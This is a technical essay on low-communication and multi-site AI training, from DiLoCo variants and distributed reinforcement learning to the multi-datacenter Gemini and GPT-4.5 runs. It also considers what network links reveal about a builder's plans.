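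### DiLoCo

Both of these methods exchange data at every step. In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, in which sites can go hundreds of steps without any exchange. It works as follows:

1. All sites start with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own share of the data for H steps, using an ordinary optimizer.
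3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the starting ones. The difference is the net change from all H steps, and the site sends it as a single update.
4. The system averages these changes across the sites.
5. A second, "outer" optimizer treats the average as if it were a gradient and applies it to θ. All sites receive the result and begin again.

DiLoCo's outer optimizer does more than average the copies. It uses Nesterov momentum, which carries part of each round's change into the next and also takes an extra step in the same direction. Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Plain averaging would give 0.92. With a common setting (a learning rate of 0.7 and momentum of 0.9), the outer optimizer would move the parameter to about 0.894 in the first round, further than either site did. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard,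 Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original team found Nesterov momentum produced much better models than plain averaging.

The original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges, which cut total traffic 500-fold with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). But the copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, and more copies make this worse. Epoch AI cites later results in which going from one copy to eight reduced quality as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If the trend continued, 10,000 copies would need about six times the computation of a centralized run. A large company would need only a few copies, one for each site, so the figure for eight is more relevant to its plans.

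The first version of DiLoCo sent all the parameters at once, so it still needed a fast link for short periods. Streaming DiLoCo, published in 2025, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. According to Epoch AI, doing this with 4-bit numbers takes about 1/100 of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

Even Streaming DiLoCo made every site wait for the slowest. The version that Google DeepMind published in April 2026 removes that wait. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains its own copy of the model without stopping for the others. A central program, the syncer, runs on ordinary processors and keeps the shared parameters. At each step it merges the learners' versions of one of the model's 24 fragments, so each fragment is merged once every 24 steps. The learners replace their version of a fragment when the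 merged one arrives.

The syncer can proceed when only one learner has reported, but it waits briefly for others if there is time. On a cluster with two types of chip running at different speeds, merging without this wait reduced a small model's average score on vision tests from 37.6 to 25.7. With the wait, the score was 37.0.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues compared the method with synchronous data parallelism on versions of Google's Gemma 4 model. The table gives average benchmark scores from runs with eight learners and no simulated failures.

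| Model | Training tokens | Text: synchronous | Text: Decoupled DiLoCo | Vision: synchronous | Vision: Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 2 billion parameters | 260 billion | 61.8 | 62.1 | 47.8 | 47.4 |
| 2 billion parameters | 1.3 trillion | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| 5 billion parameters | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
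| Mixture of experts, 2.8 billion active | 170 billion | 68.4 | 67.9 | 54.9 | 55.1 |

The differences in average scores are small and go both ways. The team also reports equal performance for a 9-billion-parameter model trained on 141 billion tokens. Scores on individual tests varied more. After identical further training, the 5-billion-parameter DiLoCo model did better than the synchronous one on a mathematics test (35.4 against 23.8) but worse on a knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4). The averages could hide a small loss of quality.

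With this method, sixteen learners did slightly worse than eight, although the team expects larger models and longer training to narrow the gap. Compressing the updates to 4 bits increased the model's error on unseen text by only 0.09%, but compressing them to 2 bits increased it by 32%.

The test over real distances used a different model, with 12 billion parameters. Eight learners in four regions of the United States trained it over links that carried 2–5 gigabits per second, according to Douillard's (2026) post on the company's website, *Decoupled DiLoCo*. Training ran at about the same speed as with all the learners in one data center, while synchronous training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The paper calls that comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large synchronous run would arrange more bandwidth in advance, and NVIDIA's result suggests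 that this would work. In simulations of eight data centers reported by Douillard, synchronous training required 198 gigabits per second, 236 times the 0.84 required by the new method.

Google DeepMind's main aim was to keep training running through hardware failures, which matter even within one site. The team simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, which means one fails every 26 seconds on average. With eight learners, the system used 88% of its capacity for useful work. Synchronous training used 58% if it could drop failed groups of chips and continue, and 27% if it could not. (Douillard's post compares the 88% only with the 27%.) A builder might therefore adopt low-communication training on a single campus with a fast network, just to lose less time to failures.

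### A run on three supercomputers

*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (Palanciyan, van Osch et al., October 2026) reports a run in which quality clearly fell. The run used a DiLoCo-style method to train one model on Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in Tennessee. The machines were up to 7,400 kilometers apart and used different chips.

The team measured quality by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the model's average loss per token on text it has not seen. A perplexity of 28 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The three-site model reached 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a centralized baseline. A two-site run did worse than both, at 37.5, and took 19 hours and 48 minutes, while the baseline took 5 hours and 41 minutes on Snellius alone.

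The model had only 0.6 billion parameters and trained on about 4 billion tokens. The gap between 34.7 and 28.2 isn't a clean measure of the effect of distance. LUMI and Frontier dropped out partway through the three-site run, and Snellius finished alone. Tuning also had a large effect, since a higher learning rate improved the centralized model's result from 28.2 to 24.5.

Several differences could explain why Google DeepMind's models did not show this loss. The models were larger and trained on more text per parameter, and Google's results were slightly worse than the synchronous baseline when training was short. Google also merged each part of the model every 24 steps, while Palanciyan and colleagues merged the whole model every 100. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

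The European and American machines stayed coordinated. Sites left the run four times, and each time the run lost only the small block of data that site was working on. Exchanging and saving the model took about 110 seconds per round, however many training steps the round contained. That was 32% of the total time with 100 steps per round but 5.7% with 1,000, although longer rounds give the copies of the model more time to diverge. The team concluded that the value of such training today is "operational rather than competitive", in that it lets researchers combine computing time that no single facility would give them.

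### Training over the internet

Small companies and volunteer networks have taken low-communication training furthest because they have no alternative. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary data parallelism would take about 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

Epoch AI found that the computation used in the largest projects training models over the internet had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020. That is roughly 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. As of December 2025, the largest completed pretraining runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, and even the top of that range was about a thousandth of what Grok 4 used. If both trends held, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI does not expect bandwidth to prevent this, but it doubts that these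 networks could gather enough chips this decade.

The run by Avraham and colleagues shows that these methods can handle unreliable machines well. Over 40 days, 330 contributors trained their 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet the model finished close to a centralized reference run. In smaller experiments, quality suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in merging the copies.

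Epoch AI thinks frontier companies are unlikely to train over the public internet, because they can afford more efficient data centers. But they could use the same methods to train across their own sites.

### Modest links and very fast links as evidence

If low-communication training works at frontier scale, a low-bandwidth link could support a very large run. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example, the sites needed 6,000 terabits per second to exchange all their gradients at every step. If they instead exchanged one twenty-fourth of the model per step, in 4-bit numbers, while computation continued, they would need about 2.5 terabits per second, which fits on four channels of a single fiber pair. An observer could not distinguish such a link from one built for ordinary customer traffic.

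Low-communication training would weaken the evidence from a modest link more than the evidence from a fast one. In the earlier illustration, 90% of builders who planned pretraining and 10% of other builders would install a fast network, so seeing one raised the probability of such a plan from 50% to 90%. If the same figures apply to very fast links between sites, seeing only a modest link lowers the probability from 50% to 10%. Now suppose that half of the builders who plan pretraining would use low-communication training, such as DiLoCo, and install only modest links. A fast link would still raise the probability to 82%, because builders relying on DiLoCo have little use for one, so those who buy one probably want synchronous training. A modest link would lower the probability only to 38%.

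How far to move towards the second case depends on whether the method works for the largest models, and published tests have used much smaller ones. The largest controlled comparison by computation is Google DeepMind's, which trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 3 × 10²² operations, around 17,000 times less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The runs over the internet used up to 20 times as much computation as Google DeepMind's, but had no equally careful baseline. The largest model by number of parameters is Covenant-72B, with 72 billion. It was still in training when Epoch AI wrote, and its developers described it in a 2026 paper.

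Cost is another reason to think most frontier builders would still choose fast links for a planned run. The buildings and racks in Epoch AI's example cost $240 billion, so a training method that wasted 1% of their capacity would waste $2.4 billion. The fast network would cost less, about $2.1 billion including the illustrative price for transceivers. Low-communication training makes more sense for a company that wants to combine sites it already has, or that cannot get permits for new fiber in time.

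## Reinforcement learning and inference across separate sites

Builders with no plans for pretraining would also buy a giant coherent cluster if reinforcement learning and inference ran much better on one. But several teams have run reinforcement learning with the trainer and the rollout machines at separate sites, in one case for a model with a trillion parameters.

### What crosses the link

*TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ByteDance uses to send updated parameters (weights) from the trainer to the rollout machines. The prompts and responses are small, but the weights can take up several terabytes. The trainer typically sends new weights every few minutes to tens of minutes, whereas pretraining exchanges gradients every few seconds.

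The table compares average traffic for a hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters, using 16 bits per gradient and 8 bits per weight. The last row assumes the trainer sends only 5 gigabytes of changes, in line with the Cursor run described below.

| What crosses the link | Size | How often | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients in pretraining | 16 terabits each way | Every 5 seconds | 3.2 terabits per second |
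| All the weights in reinforcement learning | 8 terabits | Every 10 minutes | 13 gigabits per second |
| Only the changes to the weights | 40 gigabits | Every 10 minutes | 0.07 gigabits per second |

Sending all the weights takes about 1/240 of the bandwidth that pretraining needs. At 4 bytes per token, 4,000 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each add only about 1.3 gigabits.

### A test between two ByteDance data centers

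Ye and colleagues tested this arrangement with a 9-billion-parameter model. They put 16 trainer GPUs in one data center and eight rollout GPUs in another, which had chips better suited to inference. Each machine had one 200-gigabit-per-second connection for traffic between the sites. Each copy of the model took up about 20 gigabytes across two GPUs, so the eight rollout GPUs held four copies.

In the baseline, all four copies fetched their weights over the link at once, and each rollout GPU waited 7.8 seconds in a 68-second training step. TensorHub improved on this by sending the weights over the same link once instead of four times. The first copy fetched them from the other site, and its two GPUs waited 2.5 seconds. The other six GPUs got the weights over the fast local network in 0.45 seconds, and the whole step took 60 seconds. In a further version, the weights arrived in the remote site's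 ordinary memory while its GPUs kept working, which cut the first copy's wait to 0.21 seconds.

A larger model would take longer to send. The first copy received its weights at about 64 gigabits per second. In a separate test inside one data center, ByteDance spread each copy of a mock trillion-parameter model over 16 GPUs in two machines, and the weights took an average of 3.1 seconds to arrive. If each machine instead received them from another site at 64 gigabits per second, the transfer would take about a minute. A shared fast network does save time, but a minute matters little in a step that lasts tens of minutes, especially if the rollout machines can keep working during the transfer.

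### INTELLECT-2

The company Prime Intellect used much slower links in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. One trusted cluster updated the model while volunteers around the world generated rollouts on their own GPUs (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). Validators checked the rollouts because a volunteer could have sent back fake work. Relay servers passed on each new set of weights, taking an average of 14 minutes to send 62 gigabytes, a rate of about 590 megabits per second.

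Ordinary data parallelism would have been far too slow over these connections. Prime Intellect calculated in an earlier post, *State-of-the-Art in Globally-Distributed Training* (2024), that each worker must send 2 gigabytes of gradients per step for a 1-billion-parameter model. By the same ratio, sending the gradients for INTELLECT-2 would take more than 14 minutes per update. Instead, the company sent out weights once every eight updates, and both the trainer and the volunteers kept working in the meantime.

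The trainer took 21 to 22 minutes for each round of eight updates. New weights took 14 minutes to reach the volunteers, who then needed another 22 to 29 minutes to produce enough checked rollouts. By the time a batch reached the trainer, the trainer had completed about two more rounds of updates.

The finished model was only slightly better than the starting model. It scored 78.8 on the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, up from 76.6, and 64.9 on the 2025 edition, up from 64.8. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that the starting model had already had extensive reinforcement learning, which left less to gain. The run is good evidence that the logistics work, but weaker evidence that training this way doesn't reduce quality.

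### Cursor's Composer 2

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger commercial run. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, started from Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters. It pretrained the model further on code and then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The training job used GPUs in three regions. Fireworks AI ran the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe. These clusters needed no direct connection to the training cluster.

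After every step, the trainer uploaded the changes in the weights to a shared folder in Amazon's cloud storage. Each rollout cluster downloaded them and rebuilt the model. Reinforcement learning changes the weights only slightly, so the changes compressed to "a handful of gigabytes", while the full weights would fill about a terabyte at one byte each. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a similar saving, about a hundredfold, with a method that works for models of up to 671 billion parameters. It notes that Cursor has not fully disclosed how it encodes the changes. Small projects use the same layout. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes grail, a platform on which one central trainer and scattered rollout machines exchange everything through cloud storage.

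Cursor's rollouts contained more data than plain text. The trainer has to route each token to the same experts that handled it during the rollout, so the rollout machines also send the expert choices for every layer with experts. In a model with 60 such layers, eight experts per token and 2 bytes per choice, these choices take up almost a kilobyte per token. The 4,000 rollouts in the earlier example would then total about 300 gigabits instead of 1.3, still under 4% of the 8 terabits for a full set of weights.

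Composer 2 scored 61.3 on a test of coding tasks that Cursor designed, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5. The extra pretraining may account for part of that gain. Even so, Cursor trained a commercial model using rollout clusters on two continents, linked to the trainer by ordinary cloud storage.

### How far rollouts can lag behind

Distance between sites matters in reinforcement learning mainly because it makes the rollouts, the model's attempts at tasks, older by the time they are used for training. The model trains on rollouts that an earlier version produced, and the method works best when that version is similar to the current one.

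Many teams use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts each problem several times. Each attempt gets an "advantage", which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt out of four succeeds, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. The trainer then makes the tokens of the successful attempt more likely and those of the failed attempts less likely.

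To correct for the age of the rollouts, the trainer multiplies the advantage for each token by the current model's probability of that token divided by the older version's. If the probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.6, this ratio is 1.2. The method limits the effect of ratios far from 1 because they can cause unstable updates. The correction becomes less reliable as the difference between the two versions grows.

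How quickly the two sites' copies of the model drift apart depends on the size of the updates as well as their number. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varied both in models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, using GRPO without further corrections. Training stayed stable only while S × η was below a roughly constant value, where S is the number of updates between deliveries of new weights and η is the learning rate, which scales each update. Doubling the number of updates between deliveries therefore meant halving the learning rate.

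Unstable runs could improve for a while before collapsing. The number of updates before the collapse was inversely proportional to the learning rate, so lowering the rate sometimes only postponed the failure. A short test can therefore make a long lag look safe. Before their main run, Jaghouar and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned as well with lags of up to four steps as with none. That supports their choice of a two-round lag, but it doesn't show that a much larger model could train for months with the same lag. Two rounds also amounted to at least 16 updates in the main run, though at a very low learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷.

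*GAC* (2026) reports that when an 8-billion-parameter model was trained with a lag of 16 steps, existing methods for using old rollouts scored 4 to 5 points below training without lag. The paper's new correction, also called GAC, scored 53.7%, compared with 53.8% without lag. At a lag of 32 steps, uncorrected GRPO collapsed. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that accuracy fell for every algorithm tested when the trainer made 16 updates from each batch of rollouts instead of four. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) reports that allowing more lag slowed the early part of training, even when lags were short.

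Much of this lag would exist inside a single building. It builds up while the model generates a rollout and while the finished rollout waits for the trainer. If a rollout takes 30 minutes to generate and the trainer updates the model every 10 minutes, the rollout is three updates old when it is complete, and a one-minute delay in delivering weights adds only a tenth of an update. Cursor reduced the lag by loading new weights during rollouts, so a newer version of the model generated the later tokens.

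### Why the trainer still needs a cluster

None of these runs split the trainer itself between distant sites. Cursor's trainer used eight-way expert parallelism and divided long texts among eight chips that had to exchange data at every layer. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo could in principle connect several trainers, and Jaghouar and colleagues suggest trying this.

INTELLECT-2 used 4 to 4.5 times as much computation for rollouts as for training, so the trainer did about a fifth of the work. Ye and colleagues note that rollouts can take more than 90% of the time when the same chips do both jobs. The trainer's share depends on the tasks. INTELLECT-2's trainer skipped problems on which every attempt got the same score, because these give an advantage of zero. Harder problems would mean more failed attempts, and so more rollouts for each update.

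A 1-gigawatt site would hold about 370,000 GPUs at the power per chip in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example. If the site did only reinforcement learning and the trainer needed 10–20% of the chips, only 37,000 to 74,000 GPUs would have to form a coherent cluster. The trainer's needs alone would not explain a network that joins all 370,000.

But not every team separates the trainer from the rollouts. According to *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most large-scale reinforcement learning of language models is still synchronous, meaning the system collects a full batch of rollouts, then stops to train on it. Often the same GPUs do both jobs in turn, so they all have to be on the trainer's network. Teams with separate rollout machines may also want them near the trainer. The system in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) copies weights directly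 from the trainer's GPUs to the rollout GPUs, and rollouts in progress pause until the new weights arrive. Either setup gives a builder a reason to buy a large coherent cluster even without plans for pretraining.

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Patel and AJ (June 2025) expected that companies would still need the largest multi-gigawatt sites for pretraining, but wrote that "the jury is out" on how far reinforcement learning could spread across sites. They knew of at least one AI company that was already using idle inference clusters to generate training data. These clusters are sized for peak demand, so the extra work costs the company almost nothing at other times. The Composer 2 run has since settled part of the question, at least for rollouts. It is still unclear how many companies will use several sites when they could keep everything on one.

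### Linked campuses as one training system

Nesov argued that campuses with enough bandwidth between them effectively act as a single training system, especially for reinforcement learning. He expected this to benefit companies that already had many data centers, such as Amazon and Meta.

His estimate of 300 terabits per second for pretraining on a 1-gigawatt system assumed a model with about 3.6 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights total 29 terabits. Sending them to another campus in one minute would take about 0.5 terabits per second, around 1/600 of his figure for pretraining. If the changes to the weights compressed as well as Cursor's, a few gigabits per second would be enough.

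A company could therefore truthfully say that it trains one model across several campuses even if only the reinforcement learning is spread across them. To judge whether the campuses could also pretrain together, an observer needs to know the capacity of the link between them. Half a terabit per second fits on one fiber channel, while hundreds of terabits per second are far more than a few rollout sites would need.

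### Why inference needs a rack but not a building

One part of inference, generating tokens, would be much slower if the chips running a single copy of a model were spread across distant sites. The model has to run through all its layers for each token, and it normally can't start the next token of the same answer until it has finished. With tensor parallelism, the chips that share a layer also have to exchange partial results once or twice per layer for every token.

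Suppose a model has 60 layers with two exchanges in each, and it generates 50 tokens per second for a user, or one every 20 milliseconds. If one exchange within a rack takes 2 microseconds, all 120 take 0.24 milliseconds. Using the ratios that Meta's engineers measured, the exchanges would take about 1.7 milliseconds between neighboring racks and 7.2 milliseconds between buildings, which is more than a third of the time available for each token. Over 100 kilometers of fiber, they would take at least 60 milliseconds, so the user would receive fewer than 17 tokens per second. Slower generation would also hurt reinforcement learning, because rollouts would be older by the time the model trained on them.

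Memory is another reason to buy large racks. A model answering a user keeps a KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all the text so far. Patel and AJ explain that NVIDIA's racks of 72 GPUs have room to spread this cache over many chips, so they can handle more requests at once. In reinforcement learning, the extra memory allows more attempts at each problem and longer tasks.

Inference needs fast links only within the group of chips that holds one copy of the model. Ye and colleagues describe these groups as loosely coupled, with each working at its own pace and ready for new weights at a different time. A company that only serves models therefore needs the racks but not a network that joins them all. An order for a thousand racks is little evidence of pretraining unless the company also buys the switches and fiber to connect them across a building or between sites.

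## Gemini and GPT-4.5: pretraining runs that used several data centers

Google pretrained Gemini 1 Ultra, and later the Gemini 2.5 models, on chips in several data centers at once. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster because no single cluster had enough chips available. Neither company has published the distances between its machines, so outsiders have tried to estimate them from maps of the companies' sites and from construction work.

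### Gemini 1 Ultra

Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) describes how the company trained Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models. Google used TPUv4 chips grouped into "SuperPods" of 4,096. An optical switch in each SuperPod could rearrange cubes of 64 chips into new layouts in about 10 seconds. Google kept a few cubes in each SuperPod as spares for repairs and maintenance. The company's own networks connected the SuperPods within and between data centers.

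Training was synchronous across all the SuperPods. Google divided the model among the chips inside each SuperPod and used data parallelism between SuperPods, so only gradients had to travel between data centers. Google's software scheduled these exchanges in advance to overlap them with as much computation as possible, and step times varied very little.

Google reported that 97% of the elapsed time went to useful new training steps, up from 85% before. Failures of the links between data centers therefore can't have stopped the run for more than about 3% of the time. However, slow links could have lengthened every step without affecting this figure. Google did not report the number of SuperPods, the bandwidth between data centers or the speed of a comparable run at one site.

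Google attributes the improvement to faster recovery from failures. Reloading the model from storage would have taken too long at this scale. With data parallelism, other chips hold complete copies of the model in memory, so the system could restore the failed part from one of those copies.

Google used a similar division for much smaller models. *Gemma* (2024) reports training a 7-billion-parameter model on 16 pods of 256 TPUv5e chips. Each pod held 16 copies of the model, each spread over 16 chips, and the pods combined their gradients over the data-center network. A company that already trains this way can move some pods to another building without changing the method, if the link is fast enough. Google's buildings may therefore look much the same whether or not it plans to pretrain across them.

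### Gemini 2.5

Google trained the Gemini 2.5 models on a newer chip and in larger pods. It used several pods of 8,960 TPUv5p chips each, in multiple data centers, again with synchronous data parallelism, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Without the new recovery software, each failure would have stopped training for 10 minutes or more while the run waited for healthy machines. At three failures an hour, the run would have been idle at least half the time. The software instead drops the affected group of chips, called a slice, and continues training on the others at about 97% of full speed until the slice recovers. The switch takes only tens of seconds.

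The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. About half of the remaining time, or two minutes in every hour, went to these switches, which is as long as four 30-second interruptions would take. The rest went to rare failures that the software could not handle this way. About 4.5% of the computed steps were repeats for debugging, so new steps took up roughly 89% of the run. That is lower than the 97% for Gemini 1, though Google may not have counted debugging the same way in both reports.

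A synchronous run also spreads errors between buildings. If one chip produces wrong numbers without warning, they enter the combined gradient that every copy of the model applies. Google's software repeated about 0.25% of steps because they looked suspicious, and 6% of those repeats revealed a hardware error, which is about one in every 6,700 steps overall.

None of these figures separates the links between data centers from the rest of the system. Dropping a slice could in principle keep a run going if such a link failed, which would help with the outages that threaten a run like Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example. But Google describes dropping slices only in response to localized failures.

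Google also doesn't say in this account how far apart the data centers were. Epoch AI calls them "nearby" buildings, but Google uses only the phrase "multiple datacenters" in its description of the training, which could mean neighboring buildings or separate campuses. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, was more specific about the first Gemini model, saying that the company had used several sites and several clusters within them, but he gave no distances either. The two technical reports cover models up to Gemini 2.5, so they are not evidence of how Google pretrained Gemini 3 or its successors.

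### GPT-4.5

OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025). In a video the same year, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the company needed more computing power, but "that compute was not available as part of one cluster". Lockwood transcribed the remark in his notes *GPT 4.5*.

According to *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, Deciphr AI's machine-generated notes on the conversation, the project began about two years before the video, when OpenAI knew that a big new cluster was coming. Training started after about a year of planning. OpenAI ended up needing more than one cluster, so an observer who estimated the size of the run from its largest cluster alone would have guessed too low.

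Tootoonchian said that OpenAI could not have trained the model on exactly the software it had used for GPT-4, and that the change was in "state management". The state of a training run normally includes the parameters and the optimizer's running averages, which the system needs to continue after a failure. He did not say how OpenAI changed its management of this state. Each cluster may have kept its own full set, as each site did in NVIDIA's test between Chicago and Virginia.

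Most of the problems that the OpenAI team described could have occurred in a single cluster. Deciphr AI notes that the new generation of hardware failed often early in the run and became more reliable later. Scaling up also produced more kinds of failure. One bug was in a simple addition function in PyTorch, the open-source software that many companies use for training. Few users' programs ran the faulty code, but OpenAI's did, and fixing it resolved several problems that had seemed unrelated. Early in the run, training was so slow that OpenAI estimated it had around two years left, before fixes reduced that estimate.

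OpenAI did not say how many clusters it used to train GPT-4.5, how far apart they were or whether they combined gradients at every step. A cluster can be a building, a campus or one of several separate networks on a campus, so GPT-4.5 is clear evidence of pretraining across clusters but not necessarily across distant sites.

For a run ten times larger, Tootoonchian wanted better fault tolerance so that engineers would not have to struggle to keep it going. He thought the network should work around its own faults, without the training software having to deal with them. The team also discussed whether anyone would ever train on 10 million GPUs. They thought such a run could happen, but expected it to be "semi-synchronous", with some parts of the system not communicating with each other.

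### SemiAnalysis's map of Google's sites

In September 2024, Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted that Google would carry out its next multi-site runs in two regions, one in Iowa and Nebraska and one around Columbus, Ohio.

The first region had three campuses about 15 miles (24 kilometers) apart, in Council Bluffs, Omaha and Papillion. A fourth was under construction about 50 miles (80 kilometers) away in Lincoln. Patel and colleagues expected the four to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. They expected three campuses in Ohio to reach a total of 1 gigawatt by the end of 2025. They also suggested that Google could link the two regions to train one model on several gigawatts.

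They based this on several kinds of evidence:

- Pictures of one Google campus showed large cooling towers and water pipes joining three buildings. SemiAnalysis estimated that the system could remove almost 200 megawatts of heat.
- Google already cooled its TPUs with liquid, while most other companies were only starting to do so with their AI chips. Buildings with this kind of cooling were therefore likely to hold TPUs.
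- SemiAnalysis tracked the power capacity and construction of more than 5,000 data centers, which allowed it to forecast how large each site would become.
- The Nebraska sites were expanding, and Google was upgrading the fiber between them and Council Bluffs.
- Google had already trained Gemini 1 Ultra in several data centers. Its MegaScaler software could divide a synchronous run among pods on one campus and among campuses in the same region.

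Inferring the presence of TPUs from cooling and power is reasonable, though not certain. SemiAnalysis wrote that it "believed" one building in Council Bluffs held a large number of TPUs, and acknowledged that much of the campus did ordinary computing. The presence of TPUs is weaker evidence of pretraining, because Google also used TPUs to serve its models. The best evidence for pretraining was what Google had done before, which it had described in its own publications.

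The distances are easily short enough for synchronous training. A signal takes about 0.12 milliseconds to travel 24 kilometers through fiber and 0.4 milliseconds to travel 80. Even if an exchange crossed the longer distance several times, the delay would be tiny compared with a step that lasts several seconds. Columbus is roughly 1,100 kilometers from Council Bluffs, so a signal would need at least 5.5 milliseconds each way. NVIDIA's test covered about the same distance, and training lost less than 4% of its speed.

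Bandwidth wouldn't be hard to get over the shorter distances either. Patel and colleagues explain that companies typically lay thousands of fiber pairs between data centers less than about 50 kilometers apart. The companies can plug long-range transceivers directly into their switches and combine 64 channels on each pair. At 400 gigabits per second per channel, 1,000 pairs would carry about 25 petabits per second, four times as much as each link in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example. Lincoln is beyond the usual range, but some of these transceivers reach 120 kilometers or more.

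But the same features suit other uses. Cloud companies group data centers within a region so that customers' services can survive the loss of one building, and they need good fiber to keep copies of data synchronized. Google had been expanding its large campuses for more than a decade, and it could well have built much the same sites without planning to pretrain across them.

### How the forecast has held up

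Patel and colleagues also predicted that OpenAI and Microsoft would link very large campuses for training runs that spanned the country. The table compares the main predictions with what the companies have since disclosed.

| Prediction in September 2024 | Later disclosure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google would keep training single models in several data centers | Google described such a run for Gemini 2.5 in 2025 | Confirmed |
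| Google would have gigawatt-scale groups of training sites in Ohio by the end of 2025 and in Iowa and Nebraska by 2026 | Google's accounts of training Gemini 1 and 2.5 name no sites and give no power figures | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI would expand training from one site to several | OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters but gave no locations | Partly confirmed |
| OpenAI and Microsoft would train one model across the country | Microsoft stated an aim of training across distant regions | Plan confirmed, but not a run |
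| The industry would move back towards asynchronous training | Google and OpenAI described synchronous pretraining in 2025 and 2026 | Not confirmed |

The confirmed prediction about Google is a weak test of the method, because Google had disclosed its use of several data centers for Ultra nine months before the forecast. Anyone could have made the same prediction without using maps by assuming that Google would continue the practice. Google's reports on Gemini 1 and 2.5 cannot confirm the map-based predictions about which campuses would work together and how much power they would use.

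The prediction about OpenAI was more informative, but it may have described training that had already begun. If the project began about two years before the 2025 video and planning took a year, training started around early 2024, several months before SemiAnalysis published the prediction.

Epoch AI quotes Microsoft's stated aim of enabling "large-scale distributed training" across regions that are far apart. This supports SemiAnalysis's account of the links' purpose, but it does not show that OpenAI has pretrained a model over them.

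Companies have moved to asynchronous training more slowly than expected. Patel and colleagues thought that Google's reliance on synchronous software could become a disadvantage as other companies changed their methods. Google used synchronous training again for Gemini 2.5, though its research on Decoupled DiLoCo shows that it is also working on alternatives. OpenAI has invested heavily in the MRC protocol, which is meant to make synchronous pretraining more reliable.

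### OpenAI's network after GPT-4.5

MRC does much of what Tootoonchian had asked for. He helped design the protocol and is named on the paper by Araujo and colleagues. Before MRC, according to OpenAI, a single failed link between a GPU's network card and its switch would end a training job. With MRC, the job continues somewhat more slowly. While training a recent model for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI restarted four upper-tier network switches without having to coordinate with the teams running the training jobs.

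The protocol can also send data between clusters. Each packet lists the switches it should pass through, and Araujo and colleagues write that they use an extended version of this addressing scheme "to forward between clusters". They do not say in that passage what the data is. It could be gradients from a pretraining run, but it could equally be saved models, training data or new weights for rollout machines.

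OpenAI's announcement of MRC does not describe a run that spanned two sites. Araujo and colleagues write that each of the supercomputers they had in mind runs several training jobs at once, so the size of a site is only an upper limit on the size of a run there.

In a 2026 episode of OpenAI's podcast, two of the company's network engineers talked mainly about training inside a single building, which can contain several thousand switches and millions of optical links. The transcript, StationLM's *Why AI needs a new kind of supercomputer network* (2026), also includes an answer about data centers in space, which warns that latency would be "a huge problem" for this kind of training. That warning is weak evidence about whether OpenAI could train across campuses 50 miles apart, where the delay is less than half a millisecond.

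OpenAI may also not have needed several clusters for its next major model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI could improve its models faster by expanding the later stages of training. OpenAI had to combine several clusters for GPT-4.5, but it would not have to for a run that fits in one of the 131,000-GPU clusters that MRC networks allow. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more computation than GPT-4.5, so OpenAI could need several clusters again unless single clusters grow as fast as the runs do.

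### Training chips and inference chips

Google's newest chips may give observers a more direct sign of what a site is for. In April 2026, Google announced two versions of its eighth-generation TPU, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, calls them "purpose-built architectures".

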